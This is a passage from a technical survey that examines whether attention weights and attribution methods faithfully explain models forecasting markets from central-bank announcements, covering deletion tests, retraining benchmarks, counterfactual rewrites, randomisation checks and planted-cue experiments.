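In the example, deleting "raises" moves the forecast by 0.02 points, deleting "by a quarter point" moves it by 0.03, and deleting both moves it by 0.35. Leave-one-out would therefore score both as nearly irrelevant, because the model can make nearly the same forecast from either one. Official announcements often repeat information in this way. An inflation release may give the same figure in its headline, its first paragraph and a table.

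In the sufficiency test, keeping only the word "raises" gives a forecast of −0.37 percent, close to the full forecast. Low comprehensiveness together with good sufficiency suggests that the model can get the same information elsewhere in the text.

Deleting random groups of words also helps, but the number of runs needed grows quickly with repetition. If each word is deleted with probability one half, two words that carry the same information are both missing in a quarter of the runs. Five such words are all missing in only one run in 32, so most runs would not show that the information matters.

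### What deletion tests found about attention

DeYoung and colleagues applied their scores to classifiers that add a recurrent layer and a single attention layer on top of BERT. The table gives comprehensiveness for words ranked by attention, gradients or LIME, and for words ranked at random.

| Task | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
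| Checking factual claims | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention did clearly better than random scores on film reviews but only slightly better on the other tasks. On the sentence task, its sufficiency was worse than random (0.583 against 0.487). LIME has an advantage in this comparison because its scores already come from removing words. Gradients, which lack that advantage, also beat attention on comprehensiveness in all four tasks.

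The benchmark also includes passages that people marked as evidence for the right answer. On film reviews, attention matched these passages better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement. A reader comparing the two highlights would probably have preferred attention's, although deleting the words LIME highlighted affected the model more.

### Words that push against the prediction

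Deletion tests can also show whether a word raised or lowered the output, which attention weights cannot. In another invented example, a model forecasts that a bond yield will rise by 4 hundredths of a percentage point after a central bank announces its "final" rate increase, and "final" has the darkest shade. When that word is deleted, the forecast is a rise of 7 hundredths. The word made the predicted rise smaller, but a reader would naturally take the shading to mean that it was a reason for the rise.

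Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each input, they removed the feature $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring signs, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

$$\Delta C=f(x)-f(x\setminus x^*)$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means the feature supported the prediction. A violation occurs when $\Delta C$ and the feature's score have opposite signs. For raw attention, a violation means the most heavily weighted word or image region worked against the prediction.

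| Score used for the explanation | Violations, simpler attention models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × length of the value vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

The last method multiplies each weight by how strongly the output responds to that weight, so the score can be positive or negative. A version that combines attention and gradients across all layers had the lowest rate for transformers, 21.2 percent. Raw attention was hardly better than random scores for these models. The transformers answered questions about images, so they combined two kinds of data, as text-fusion forecasters do, but the evidence doesn't transfer directly to forecasting.

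Liu and colleagues attribute attention's poor results to its lack of a sign, but their follow-up suggests that this is only part of the explanation. On restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, raw attention had a violation rate of 31 percent. Adding only the gradient's sign reduced the rate to 16 percent, adding only its size reduced it to 15 percent, and adding both reduced it to 2 percent. Attention therefore seems to select the wrong words as well as failing to show the direction of their effect.

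The test is also a little harsh on attention, since it treats every positive weight as a sign that the word supported the prediction. If a highlight means only that a word mattered, shading "final" is correct. The shading becomes a problem when someone uses it to explain why the model forecast a rise.

### Attribution methods in place of attention

Bastings and Filippova argue that people who want to know which words matter to a prediction should use attribution methods, which are designed for that purpose. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and deletion all account for the whole calculation from the words to the output. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients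 as the standard could simply use them instead.

They assume the user is a developer who wants faithful scores, and they accept that attention may suit other users and purposes. They do not endorse any particular attribution method, and they warn that some are unreliable.

The choice of method matters a great deal because attribution methods disagree with one another. One group of researchers found no strong correlation between any two explanations of a transformer and concluded that the field should stop judging attention by how well its ranking matches another method's.

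Deletion tests offer a way to choose between explanations because they measure the model's output instead of how well the explanations agree. Liu and colleagues' results only partly support abandoning attention. On the simpler models, Integrated Gradients had an average comprehensiveness of 0.370, against 0.248 for raw attention. On transformers, raw attention scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients, at 0.136 against 0.120, while the method that combines attention and gradients across layers reached 0.318. Bastings and Filippova seem right that a highlight should take account of the whole calculation, but a method that does so can still perform worse than attention on a particular model.

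### Learning which attention heads to use

More recent work has found a better use for attention weights. Developers often average them over all the heads in a model, which gives uninformative heads the same influence as informative ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, scores token $i$ as

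$$s_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the token, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients using deletion experiments on 2,000 training examples. They ran 32 random deletions on each example, removing each token with probability one half. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the probability that the model would still write its original answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it is done only once, and scoring a new text afterward requires no deletions.

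The coefficients can change which word is darkest. Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives "raises" a weight of 0.2 and "elevated" 0.6, while the second gives them 0.7 and 0.1. Averaging the heads gives "raises" 0.45 and "elevated" 0.35, so "raises" is darkest. If deletions show that the first head is a much better guide, its coefficient might be 0.9 and the other's 0.1. "Raises" then scores 0.25 and "elevated" 0.55, so "elevated" becomes the darkest word.

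Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The tasks included summarizing news, answering questions and drawing conclusions from written reasoning. AT2 consistently predicted the effects of deletions better than averaged attention or gradients did. It did about as well as the far slower method of fitting a separate linear model to many deletions of each text. Averaged attention was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 still worked well, so the attention weights did contain the information and averaging had obscured it.

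There was no simple rule for finding the useful heads. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that they reflect the model more than the type of text.

AT2 adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent interactions between words. This matters for announcements, where "raises" might become important only when "by a quarter point" is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also trained and tested the method on the same kind of deletion, which blocks attention to the removed tokens in every layer. Their results show that attention can predict the effects of this operation, but any flaw in the operation affects both the training and the test.

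The method could be adapted to a forecaster fairly easily by replacing the probability of the original answer with the forecast and keeping the rest the same. Data might be scarcer, since the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected for CAMEF has only 913 US reports on unemployment claims, even though they come out weekly. But a single cross-attention layer with eight heads has only eight coefficients to learn, compared with hundreds in a language model.

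### The problem of unnatural texts

Deleting "raises" from the headline leaves "Committee rates by a quarter point", which no central bank would publish. If the forecast changes, the model may have relied on the word, or it may be responding to a kind of text that was absent from its training data. Deletion can also create a new meaning instead of removing one. For example, deleting "not" from "will not raise rates" turns the phrase into an announcement of an increase.

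Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how large this effect can be in image classifiers. Their model classified 76.68 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each picture's pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained new models on pictures damaged in the same way, and accuracy recovered to 63.53 percent. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information, and the original model had failed mainly because they were unlike the pictures it was trained on.

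Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, removes them from every training and test example, trains a new model on the result, and measures how much accuracy falls. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. When the informative features were ranked last, the worst possible ranking, accuracy without retraining still fell fairly quickly, as if the ranking were good. ROAR correctly showed no loss until the 12 uninformative features had been removed. On real images, removing the pixels that gradients or Integrated Gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels.

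ROAR's weakness is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the model whose explanation is being tested. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, notes that ROAR reveals more about which features are important in the dataset than about a particular model. This can cause a faithful highlight to fail the test. For example, a forecasting model might ignore rate decisions and rely on the dates in announcements, and a highlight might correctly mark those dates. When ROAR removes the dates, the retrained model learns to use the rate decisions instead, so accuracy barely falls and the highlight is judged unfaithful.

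Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove with a two-feature example that explanations can score better on ROAR after losing all information about the model. Only the first feature predicts the label. Half of the explanations mark the first feature and half mark the second, depending on the model. Replacing them all with an explanation that always marks the first improves the score. Similarly, shading the rate decision in every central bank statement could score well for every forecasting model, whichever words each one uses.

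Their experiments show this happens in practice. Blurring an explanation cannot add information about the model, but Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because it makes the removed pixels form connected areas. With half of each picture removed, retrained models identified birds with 71 percent accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 percent if they formed a single random rectangle. Tests on text may have a similar bias, since removing a whole sentence probably destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered words.

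Retrained models can also learn from the gaps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the new model an extra cue. In an announcement, a gap after "Committee" might indicate that a decision verb stood there.

Madsen and colleagues proposed a version of ROAR for text that masks the tokens scored as important in rounds, retraining the model after each one. If the scores are also recalculated after each round, this should help when words repeat the same information, because "by a quarter point" can rise in the ranking once "raises" is masked. The method still tests a series of new models rather than the original.

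To test a highlight on one forecaster, controls that need less computation may be more useful than retraining. Deleting the same number of random words leaves as many gaps in the text, so if deleting the highlighted words has a much larger effect, that effect is less likely to come from the gaps alone. When the highlights are whole sentences, the random deletions should be whole sentences too. Testers can also vary how they remove words. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three methods: cutting tokens out, blocking attention to them and replacing them with a placeholder. A result that holds for all three is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one method, but all three leave the model with an incomplete text.

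### Rewriting the announcement

A fluent rewrite avoids gaps by replacing words with others that would fit in the same place. It also tests something slightly different from deletion. Changing a reported rate increase to a cut measures how the model's output responds to the opposite decision rather than to a missing one. For announcements this is often the more useful comparison, because central bank statements hardly ever omit the decision.

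Zhang and colleagues produced thousands of rewritten US announcements for CAMEF. They describe a line of earlier work in which people wrote such counterfactual texts by hand, followed by templates, trained text generators and, most recently, prompts for large language models. Their own procedure uses LLaMA-3 8B, a language model, in three steps:

1. The model summarizes each section of an announcement and then combines the summaries, with instructions to keep the key variables.
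2. It rates the sentiment of the summary on a scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.
3. It writes new versions for other sentiment levels. The prompt tells it to change key facts and information to match the target, and to leave the format and neutral content alone.

A report of falling unemployment might become one of rising unemployment, with a new figure and gloomier wording but the same structure. Each announcement has ten of these counterfactual versions by default.

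Zhang and colleagues made them for training and did not use them to test highlights. During training, CAMEF compares the vector of the real text, $P$, and that of a counterfactual, $P'$, with the vector $T$ of the prices leading up to the release:

$$\mathcal L=\max\big(0,\;d(P,T)-d(P',T)+1\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance. If the real text is 0.4 from the prices and the counterfactual is 0.9 away, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the counterfactual is at least 1 further away than the real text. CAMEF also uses announcements of other types from nearby dates as wrong answers.

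Removing this part of the training raised the average error over five assets at all three forecast lengths, for example from 0.00124 to 0.00170 for one-day forecasts. The benefit was uneven, and for two-day forecasts of the S&P 500 the error was 0.00107 with it and 0.00106 without it. As with GS-Fuse's word matching, better accuracy doesn't show which words the finished model uses.

The same texts could also be used as a test by giving them to a finished forecaster while keeping the prices fixed. In the earlier invented example, suppose that changing "raises" to "cuts" moves the forecast from −0.50 to +0.30 percent, while changing "elevated" to "subdued" moves it only to −0.42. A highlight with "elevated" as its darkest word would then be a poor guide to what the forecast depends on. The rewrite also shows a dependence on "raises" that leave-one-out missed, because "by a quarter point" no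 longer suggests an increase when it follows "cuts".

CAMEF's counterfactuals alter figures and tone throughout the text. Like replacing the whole text, this can show that the forecast responds to an announcement's content, but not which word is responsible. Testing a highlight requires two narrower rewrites, one that changes only the highlighted words and one that changes a similar number of other meaningful words. If the highlight is faithful, the first should usually move the forecast more. The size of the effect also depends on the replacement, since "holds" might move the forecast less than "cuts", so the tester should choose replacements before looking at the results.

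The rewriting itself can also affect the forecast. Because LLaMA-3 worked from summaries, each counterfactual should be compared with the unaltered summary. Comparing it with the original announcement would mix the effect of the new facts with the effect of shortening the text. It would also help to have LLaMA-3 rewrite the summary without changing its sentiment. If this version changes the forecast nearly as much as a reversed decision does, the forecasting model is probably responding to style.

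Even fluent rewrites can be unrealistic. A rewrite that changes the unemployment rate but not the number of unemployed people contradicts itself. One that adds a surprise rate cut but leaves prices unchanged may also conflict with those prices, which had already adjusted to an expected increase. Expert rewrites, such as the alternative drafts of policy statements that Federal Reserve staff prepare, should contain fewer contradictions, but they could still conflict with the unchanged prices.

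CAMEF would be awkward to test with its own counterfactuals, because it was trained to place them far from the matching prices. A large change in its forecast might reflect that training more than the altered facts. The result would be easier to interpret with a forecaster that was not trained on the counterfactuals.

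## Controls with a known answer: randomised models and planted cues

When researchers delete or rewrite a word and the forecast moves, they don't know how far it should have moved. They can avoid this problem by setting up a case where they know the right answer. One way is to randomise a model, which destroys what it has learned, so any explanation of that learning has to change. Another is to train a model on data in which a word they chose decides the outcome, then check whether the explanation marks that word.

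### Scrambling what the model has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps, which explain an image classifier's output by shading pixels, much as a highlight shades words. The researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map after each step. In a separate run, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. A fully randomised network retains nothing from training, so if its map of a bird looks the same as the original, the map cannot be showing what the trained network had learned.

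They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | How it scores pixels | After scrambling the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Response of the output to a tiny change in the pixel | Map changes |
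| GradCAM | Gradients at a late layer, which give a coarse map | Map changes |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Map stays the same |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Map stays the same |
| Integrated Gradients | Averaged gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Map looks similar, but the signs change |

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Objects have edges, so people may well find such a map convincing.

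Integrated Gradients is a less clear case. A black pixel has the value zero and scores zero whatever its gradient, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible after any scrambling. Scrambling does change the signs of the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers, but much of the correlation remained when they ignored the signs. A display that shows only the size of the scores would look the same if three scores changed from 3, −2 and 1 to −3, 2 and −1.

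### Why a failed check may not condemn a method

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and their maps will be similar even if the method is sound. So they designed tasks in which the label depended on only part of the picture. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of the digit was missing, and in another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided BackProp, which had failed the check before, passed it on these tasks because its maps for trained and random networks clearly differed.

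The result of a randomisation check also depends on how researchers compare the maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method can get an excellent score by producing noise, because two sets of random numbers have nothing in common. They also showed that a faithful map should keep part of its pattern when only the upper layers are randomised. The upper layers cannot respond to anything the lower layers filter out, such as the grass behind a golfer, and skip connections carry some information past the randomised layers unchanged. In their experiments, Guided BackProp did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation check but better when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output. They recommend using the check only to establish whether randomisation affects an explanation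 at all, not to rank methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions of the test. The first reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture, but it narrowed the largest gap between methods only a little, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second scrambles every layer and measures whether the scores become more disordered, which avoids comparing two maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the original procedure, applying it to a new image model, and found more similarity with one correlation measure than with another.

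None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. This condition is necessary but weak, since random shading would meet it.

### What should happen to a highlighted announcement

Findings about attribution methods on images don't carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, randomised the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier from the top down. The median similarity between the words' new Integrated Gradients scores and the originals soon fell to near zero. Each word's score is a sum over hundreds of vector entries, and the researchers think the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the scores don't preserve a visible outline of the input as they do for images. They tested attribution methods but not attention.

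Much of the answer for attention and alignment scores follows from the equations. The table assumes a forecaster with a single cross-attention layer on top of its text encoder. The fourth column is for a side-branch score like GS-Fuse's salience.

| Part scrambled | Forecast | Attention highlight | Side-branch highlight | Scores from deleting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | changes | cannot change | cannot change | should change |
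| Fusion gate, or the values in cross-attention | changes | cannot change | cannot change | should change |
| Queries and keys in cross-attention | changes | should change | cannot change | should change |
| Text encoder | changes | should change | should change | should change |

An attention weight depends on the queries and keys, neither of which involves the decoder's parameters. Suppose "raises" has a weight of 0.6 and the value vector (1, 0), and "elevated" has a weight of 0.4 and the value vector (0, 1), so the decoder receives (0.6, 0.4). If the decoder multiplies the two entries by −0.5 and −0.1 and adds the results, the forecast is −0.30 − 0.04 = −0.34 percent, mostly from "raises". With random multipliers of 0.02 and −0.7, the forecast is 0.012 − 0.28, or about −0.27 percent, nearly all from "elevated". The highlight is the same in both cases, with "raises" darker.

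The unchanged highlight correctly records where the model put its weight, but it is wrong about what the forecast depends on for at least one of the two decoders. It may still be right for the trained decoder, because training adjusted the attention weights and the decoder together, but a reader could not detect a mismatch from the highlight alone. In a model with several layers of cross-attention, scrambling the values in an early layer can change the weights in later layers, although the final decoder still does not affect any of them.

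The table also shows why testers should scramble one part at a time. If they scrambled all of GS-Fuse, its salience scores and forecasts would both change, and the highlight would appear to pass. Scrambling only the decoder would reveal that the scores and forecasts are separate.

### Sensible highlights from an untrained forecaster

Many forecasting models, including GS-Fuse, take their word vectors from a pretrained language model whose parameters stay fixed. Those vectors already group words by meaning and use, so even layers with random weights on top of them can produce orderly highlights.

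Suppose a salience score is $w\cdot h_j$, where $h_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and the entries of $w$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gap between the scores of two tokens then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, the scores of two policy verbs whose vectors are 5 apart typically differ by 0.5, while those of a policy verb and an article that are 20 apart differ by 2. After the softmax, a gap of 0.5 makes one weight 1.6 times the other, and a gap of 2 makes it 7.4 times. Words of a similar kind therefore tend to get similar shading. In some random draws the policy verbs will be dark, and the highlights will look as if the model had learned to focus on monetary policy.

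Experiments on language models confirm that random layers preserve some of this order. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in three models and in copies with random parameters. The random copies scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained models 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random copies' scores to similarities between the input vectors. Some measures barely separate random models from trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) had a language model describe internal features, then measured how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. Features from randomised models generally scored closer to those from trained models than to a chance-level control.

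The randomised model therefore has to keep whatever information the input already provides. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) kept a language model's initial word vectors and scrambled the layers above them 100 times. A linear formula could still recover about 38 percent of the variation in spatial position from the last layer. The trained model did significantly better, and only this improvement is evidence of what its layers had learned.

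For an announcement model, the equivalent test is to keep the pretrained text encoder, randomise the parameters of the remaining layers many times, and make a highlight each time. If readers find these highlights about as sensible as the trained model's, then looking sensible is no evidence that the model learned anything from forecasting. If the trained model's highlight is clearly different, it has passed a harder test than looking sensible, but the forecasts may still not use the information it shows. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *TimeSAE* for time-series models, which may encode information that their predictions do not use.

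Label shuffling also needs adapting. The tester should keep each price history with its true outcome and shuffle only the announcements, because otherwise the numerical part of the model would break down too. A forecaster trained on these false pairs can memorize them, probably using dates and other unique details, or learn to ignore the text. If it ignores the text, its attention highlight will still shade some words darkly. If these are the same policy words as before, the link between announcements and market movements cannot be the reason the original model shaded them.

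### Planting a word that decides the answer

Randomising a model can expose highlights that don't depend on it, but it can't show that a highlight marks the words the model relies on. Passages that people mark as evidence can't be used to check this either, because the model may use other clues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, therefore values planted cues as a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on.

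Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial examples to three text datasets, making each 20 percent larger. They took real texts, inserted made-up tokens, and set the labels according to one of three rules:

- A single token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if a second token is also present.
- The order of two tokens decides the label.

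For the rules with two tokens, they also inserted one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model could not infer the label from that token alone.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts containing the cues, these models were all at least 99.7 percent accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, as expected by chance. For film reviews, the table shows precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue. They counted only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others.

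| Method and model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient length, recurrent model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × input, recurrent model | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME, recurrent model | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT but found only about half of the two-token cues in the recurrent model. Gradient × input found every single-token cue in the recurrent model but only 35 percent of the tokens when context mattered. Small changes in settings also had large effects. For the single-token rule in BERT, replacing one neutral reference token with another cut the precision of Integrated Gradients from 0.99 to 0.28. A good result therefore applies only to the method, settings, model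 and kind of rule tested.

Bastings and colleagues did not score attention, but *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) did. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model may ignore a planted cue if the original text also predicts the label. To rule this out, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. Without the cue, a two-class model's expected accuracy then can't exceed the larger of $r$ and $1-r$. At $r=0.7$ the ceiling is 70 percent, so a model that reaches 95 percent on a large test set must be using the cue.

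One study tested saliency maps, attention and models that select words before classifying a text, and found deficiencies in all three. On bird photographs with planted changes such as a watermark or blurring, none of five saliency methods consistently gave nearly all its credit to the altered area, although accurate networks had to rely on it. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of its credit on areas that covered 40 percent of the picture. If the encoder had copied the cue's information to other positions, an attention highlight could fail such a test even though it showed the weights correctly.

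### More realistic cues

A made-up token that always decides the label is an extreme case. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names in film reviews, planting one actor in positive reviews and another in negative ones. After GPT-2 was trained on data with the names in about 0.3 percent of reviews, its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 percent when they contained the name planted in negative reviews. Its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 percent when they contained the name planted in positive ones. Even a cue that matched the label only 80 percent of the time, and appeared in only 0.1 percent of reviews, reduced accuracy by 4 percent.

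Attention helped to find the cue here. One late-layer head gave more weight to the planted names than to random ones. Eshuijs and colleagues confirmed this head's role by copying internal values from a run with the "bad" name into a run with a random name. When they transferred only the signals that passed from an early layer through a few such heads, they reproduced 57 percent of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69 percent on negative ones. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found heads that concentrate on a planted trigger word in altered models but not in clean ones.

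A highlight could still miss such a cue, because some attention heads may clearly give it high weight while the display uses other weights. Eshuijs and colleagues found the important heads by intervening in the model, and warn that attention scores alone can mislead.

### A planted cue for an announcement model

None of these experiments used a forecasting model, but the design is easy to adapt. A tester could choose two neutral phrases, such as "as previously scheduled" and "in regular session", and insert one of them at random into each training announcement. The tester then adds 0.2 percentage points to the market movement after the release if the announcement contains the first phrase, and subtracts 0.2 if it contains the second. Prices before the release must stay unchanged, or the model could infer the shift from them. Giving every announcement one of the phrases avoids a problem described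 by Zhou and colleagues, in which a model relies on the absence of a cue and the highlight has nothing to mark.

After training, the tester swaps the phrases in new announcements, keeping the prices fixed. The forecast should move by about 0.4 points, while the forecast of a model trained on the original data should hardly change. If the model trained on the planted data doesn't respond either, it has not learned the rule, and missing the phrases doesn't count against the highlight. The model may need a larger share of planted examples than the 0.3 percent used in the film reviews, which would be fewer than three of 913 announcements.

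The highlights are worth scoring only then, by counting how many of the darkest tokens belong to the planted phrase. A third phrase, inserted at random with no effect on the market, would be a decoy. If the highlights mark the decoy as often as the planted phrase, they probably reflect unusual wording.

Success would show that the method can find one fixed phrase with a constant effect in a model trained for the test, not in the model that makes the real forecasts. Because the effect of a real announcement depends on what investors expected, a harder version could make the first phrase raise the market after a week of falling prices and lower it after a week of rising prices. The model would then have to combine text and numbers. The drop from 1.00 to 0.35 when Bastings and colleagues made a second token necessary is a good reason to run both versions.

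## Alignment scores checked against known matches in translation and image models

Planted cues test whether a highlight finds the words that a model's output depends on. An alignment score is meant to show whether two things correspond, such as the word "raises" and a sudden fall in a stock index. Correspondence and dependence can each occur without the other. In the greeting "ladies and gentlemen", "gentlemen" corresponds to the German "kollegen", but a translator who has already written "ladies and" can supply "gentlemen" without looking at the German. The choice of an English verb may also depend on the German subject, even though the subject corresponds to a different English word.

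Correspondence therefore needs its own evidence, from cases where someone already knows the right matches. Translation and labelled pictures provide many such cases.

### Attention and matching words in translation

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, checked whether the source word with the most attention was the one that matched the translated word. They took the correct matches from fast-align, a program that works out matching words from large collections of translated text. Attention agreed with fast-align for 72.5 to 78.0 percent of words in five language directions, but for only 14.9 percent from German to English. In one German example, attention was off by one word throughout, although the model translated well. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for this. The encoder was recurrent, so a word's content may have been available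 at the neighbouring position. Fast-align also makes mistakes, which may account for some of the disagreements.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used matches marked by people instead, in 508 German–English sentence pairs. The annotators had labelled 91 percent of the links between words as sure and the rest as possible. The usual measure of disagreement is the alignment error rate,

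$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

where $A$ is the set of links to be tested, $S$ the sure links and $P$ all the marked links, sure or possible. If a model proposes ten links for a sentence with ten sure ones, and six of its links are sure and one more is possible, the rate is 1 − (6 + 7)/20 = 0.35.

When each translated word was linked to the source word with the highest attention weight, the links had an error rate of 0.60 in a simple translation model and 0.37 in a better one. GIZA++, an older alignment program, had a rate of 0.31. The model with the more accurate links also translated better, but Ghader and Monz did not find the same pattern when they compared types of words. The better model gave 68 percent of its attention to the matching word when producing a noun and 49 percent when producing a verb, yet it predicted verbs more accurately. Much of the remaining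 attention for verbs went to adverbs (including negation), auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects.

Ghader and Monz conclude that attention to words other than the matching one captures useful context. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the translations got worse without that attention, and verbs may simply be easier to predict than nouns.

### Wrong matches that say something about the prediction

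In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) tested a transformer on the same 508 sentence pairs. The table shows error rates in percent for the best layer. A translation model reads the word it has just written to predict the next one, so a tester can assign its attention at that step to either word.

| Source of the links | Attention assigned to the next word | Attention assigned to the word just written |
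|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over heads | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Attention × vector length | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention, ignoring sentence-ending tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| The same, with influential heads weighted more | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

When Ferrando and Costa-jussà assigned attention to the next word, about 60 percent of the errors matched an English word to the German full stop or end-of-sentence marker. To find out why, they added a little random noise to the vectors of the German words and measured how much the probability of each English word varied, then did the same with the English words already written. In a sentence containing "ladies and gentlemen", predicting "gentlemen" depended largely on the English text, especially "ladies". Predicting the first piece of the surname "Burtone", which the model could not have guessed, depended almost entirely on the German.

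When the model relied on the English text to produce a word, such as "gentlemen", it tended to give a lot of attention to the ending tokens, at least one of which had a value vector close to zero. That token is an attention sink, and weight placed on it leaves the model to continue from what it has already written. Matching "gentlemen" with a full stop is wrong as a translation, but it correctly indicates that the model was making little use of the German.

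The two columns of the table also show that the properties are distinct. Assigning attention to the word just written gives much better matches from the same model, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà don't do this in their main analysis because it shows less about how the German words influence the next prediction.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also claim, in the second half of their title, that attention accounts for most of what the model predicts, but their evidence supports something narrower. They analyze one sentence in detail and report counts for the whole test set. For example, most of the attention went to ending tokens for 49 percent of prepositions and similar words, compared with 12 percent of verbs. These results help show how much the model used the German sentence, but not which German word was decisive. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*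 (2019) had already given an example in which two different attention patterns led to the same predicted word.

In a model that forecasts from announcements, heavy shading on a final full stop could likewise be a sign that the forecast hardly uses the text. This is another reason not to hide such tokens.

### Words and moments in speech

Speech recognition is closer to forecasting because it links words to points in time. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, note that developers already use cross-attention to estimate when a speaker said each word. That use concerns which part of the sound corresponds to each word, whereas the researchers tested how much the model's output depends on each part. They blanked out random parts of the sound 20,000 times, measured how much the model's probabilities for each word changed, and compared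 these changes with the attention weights.

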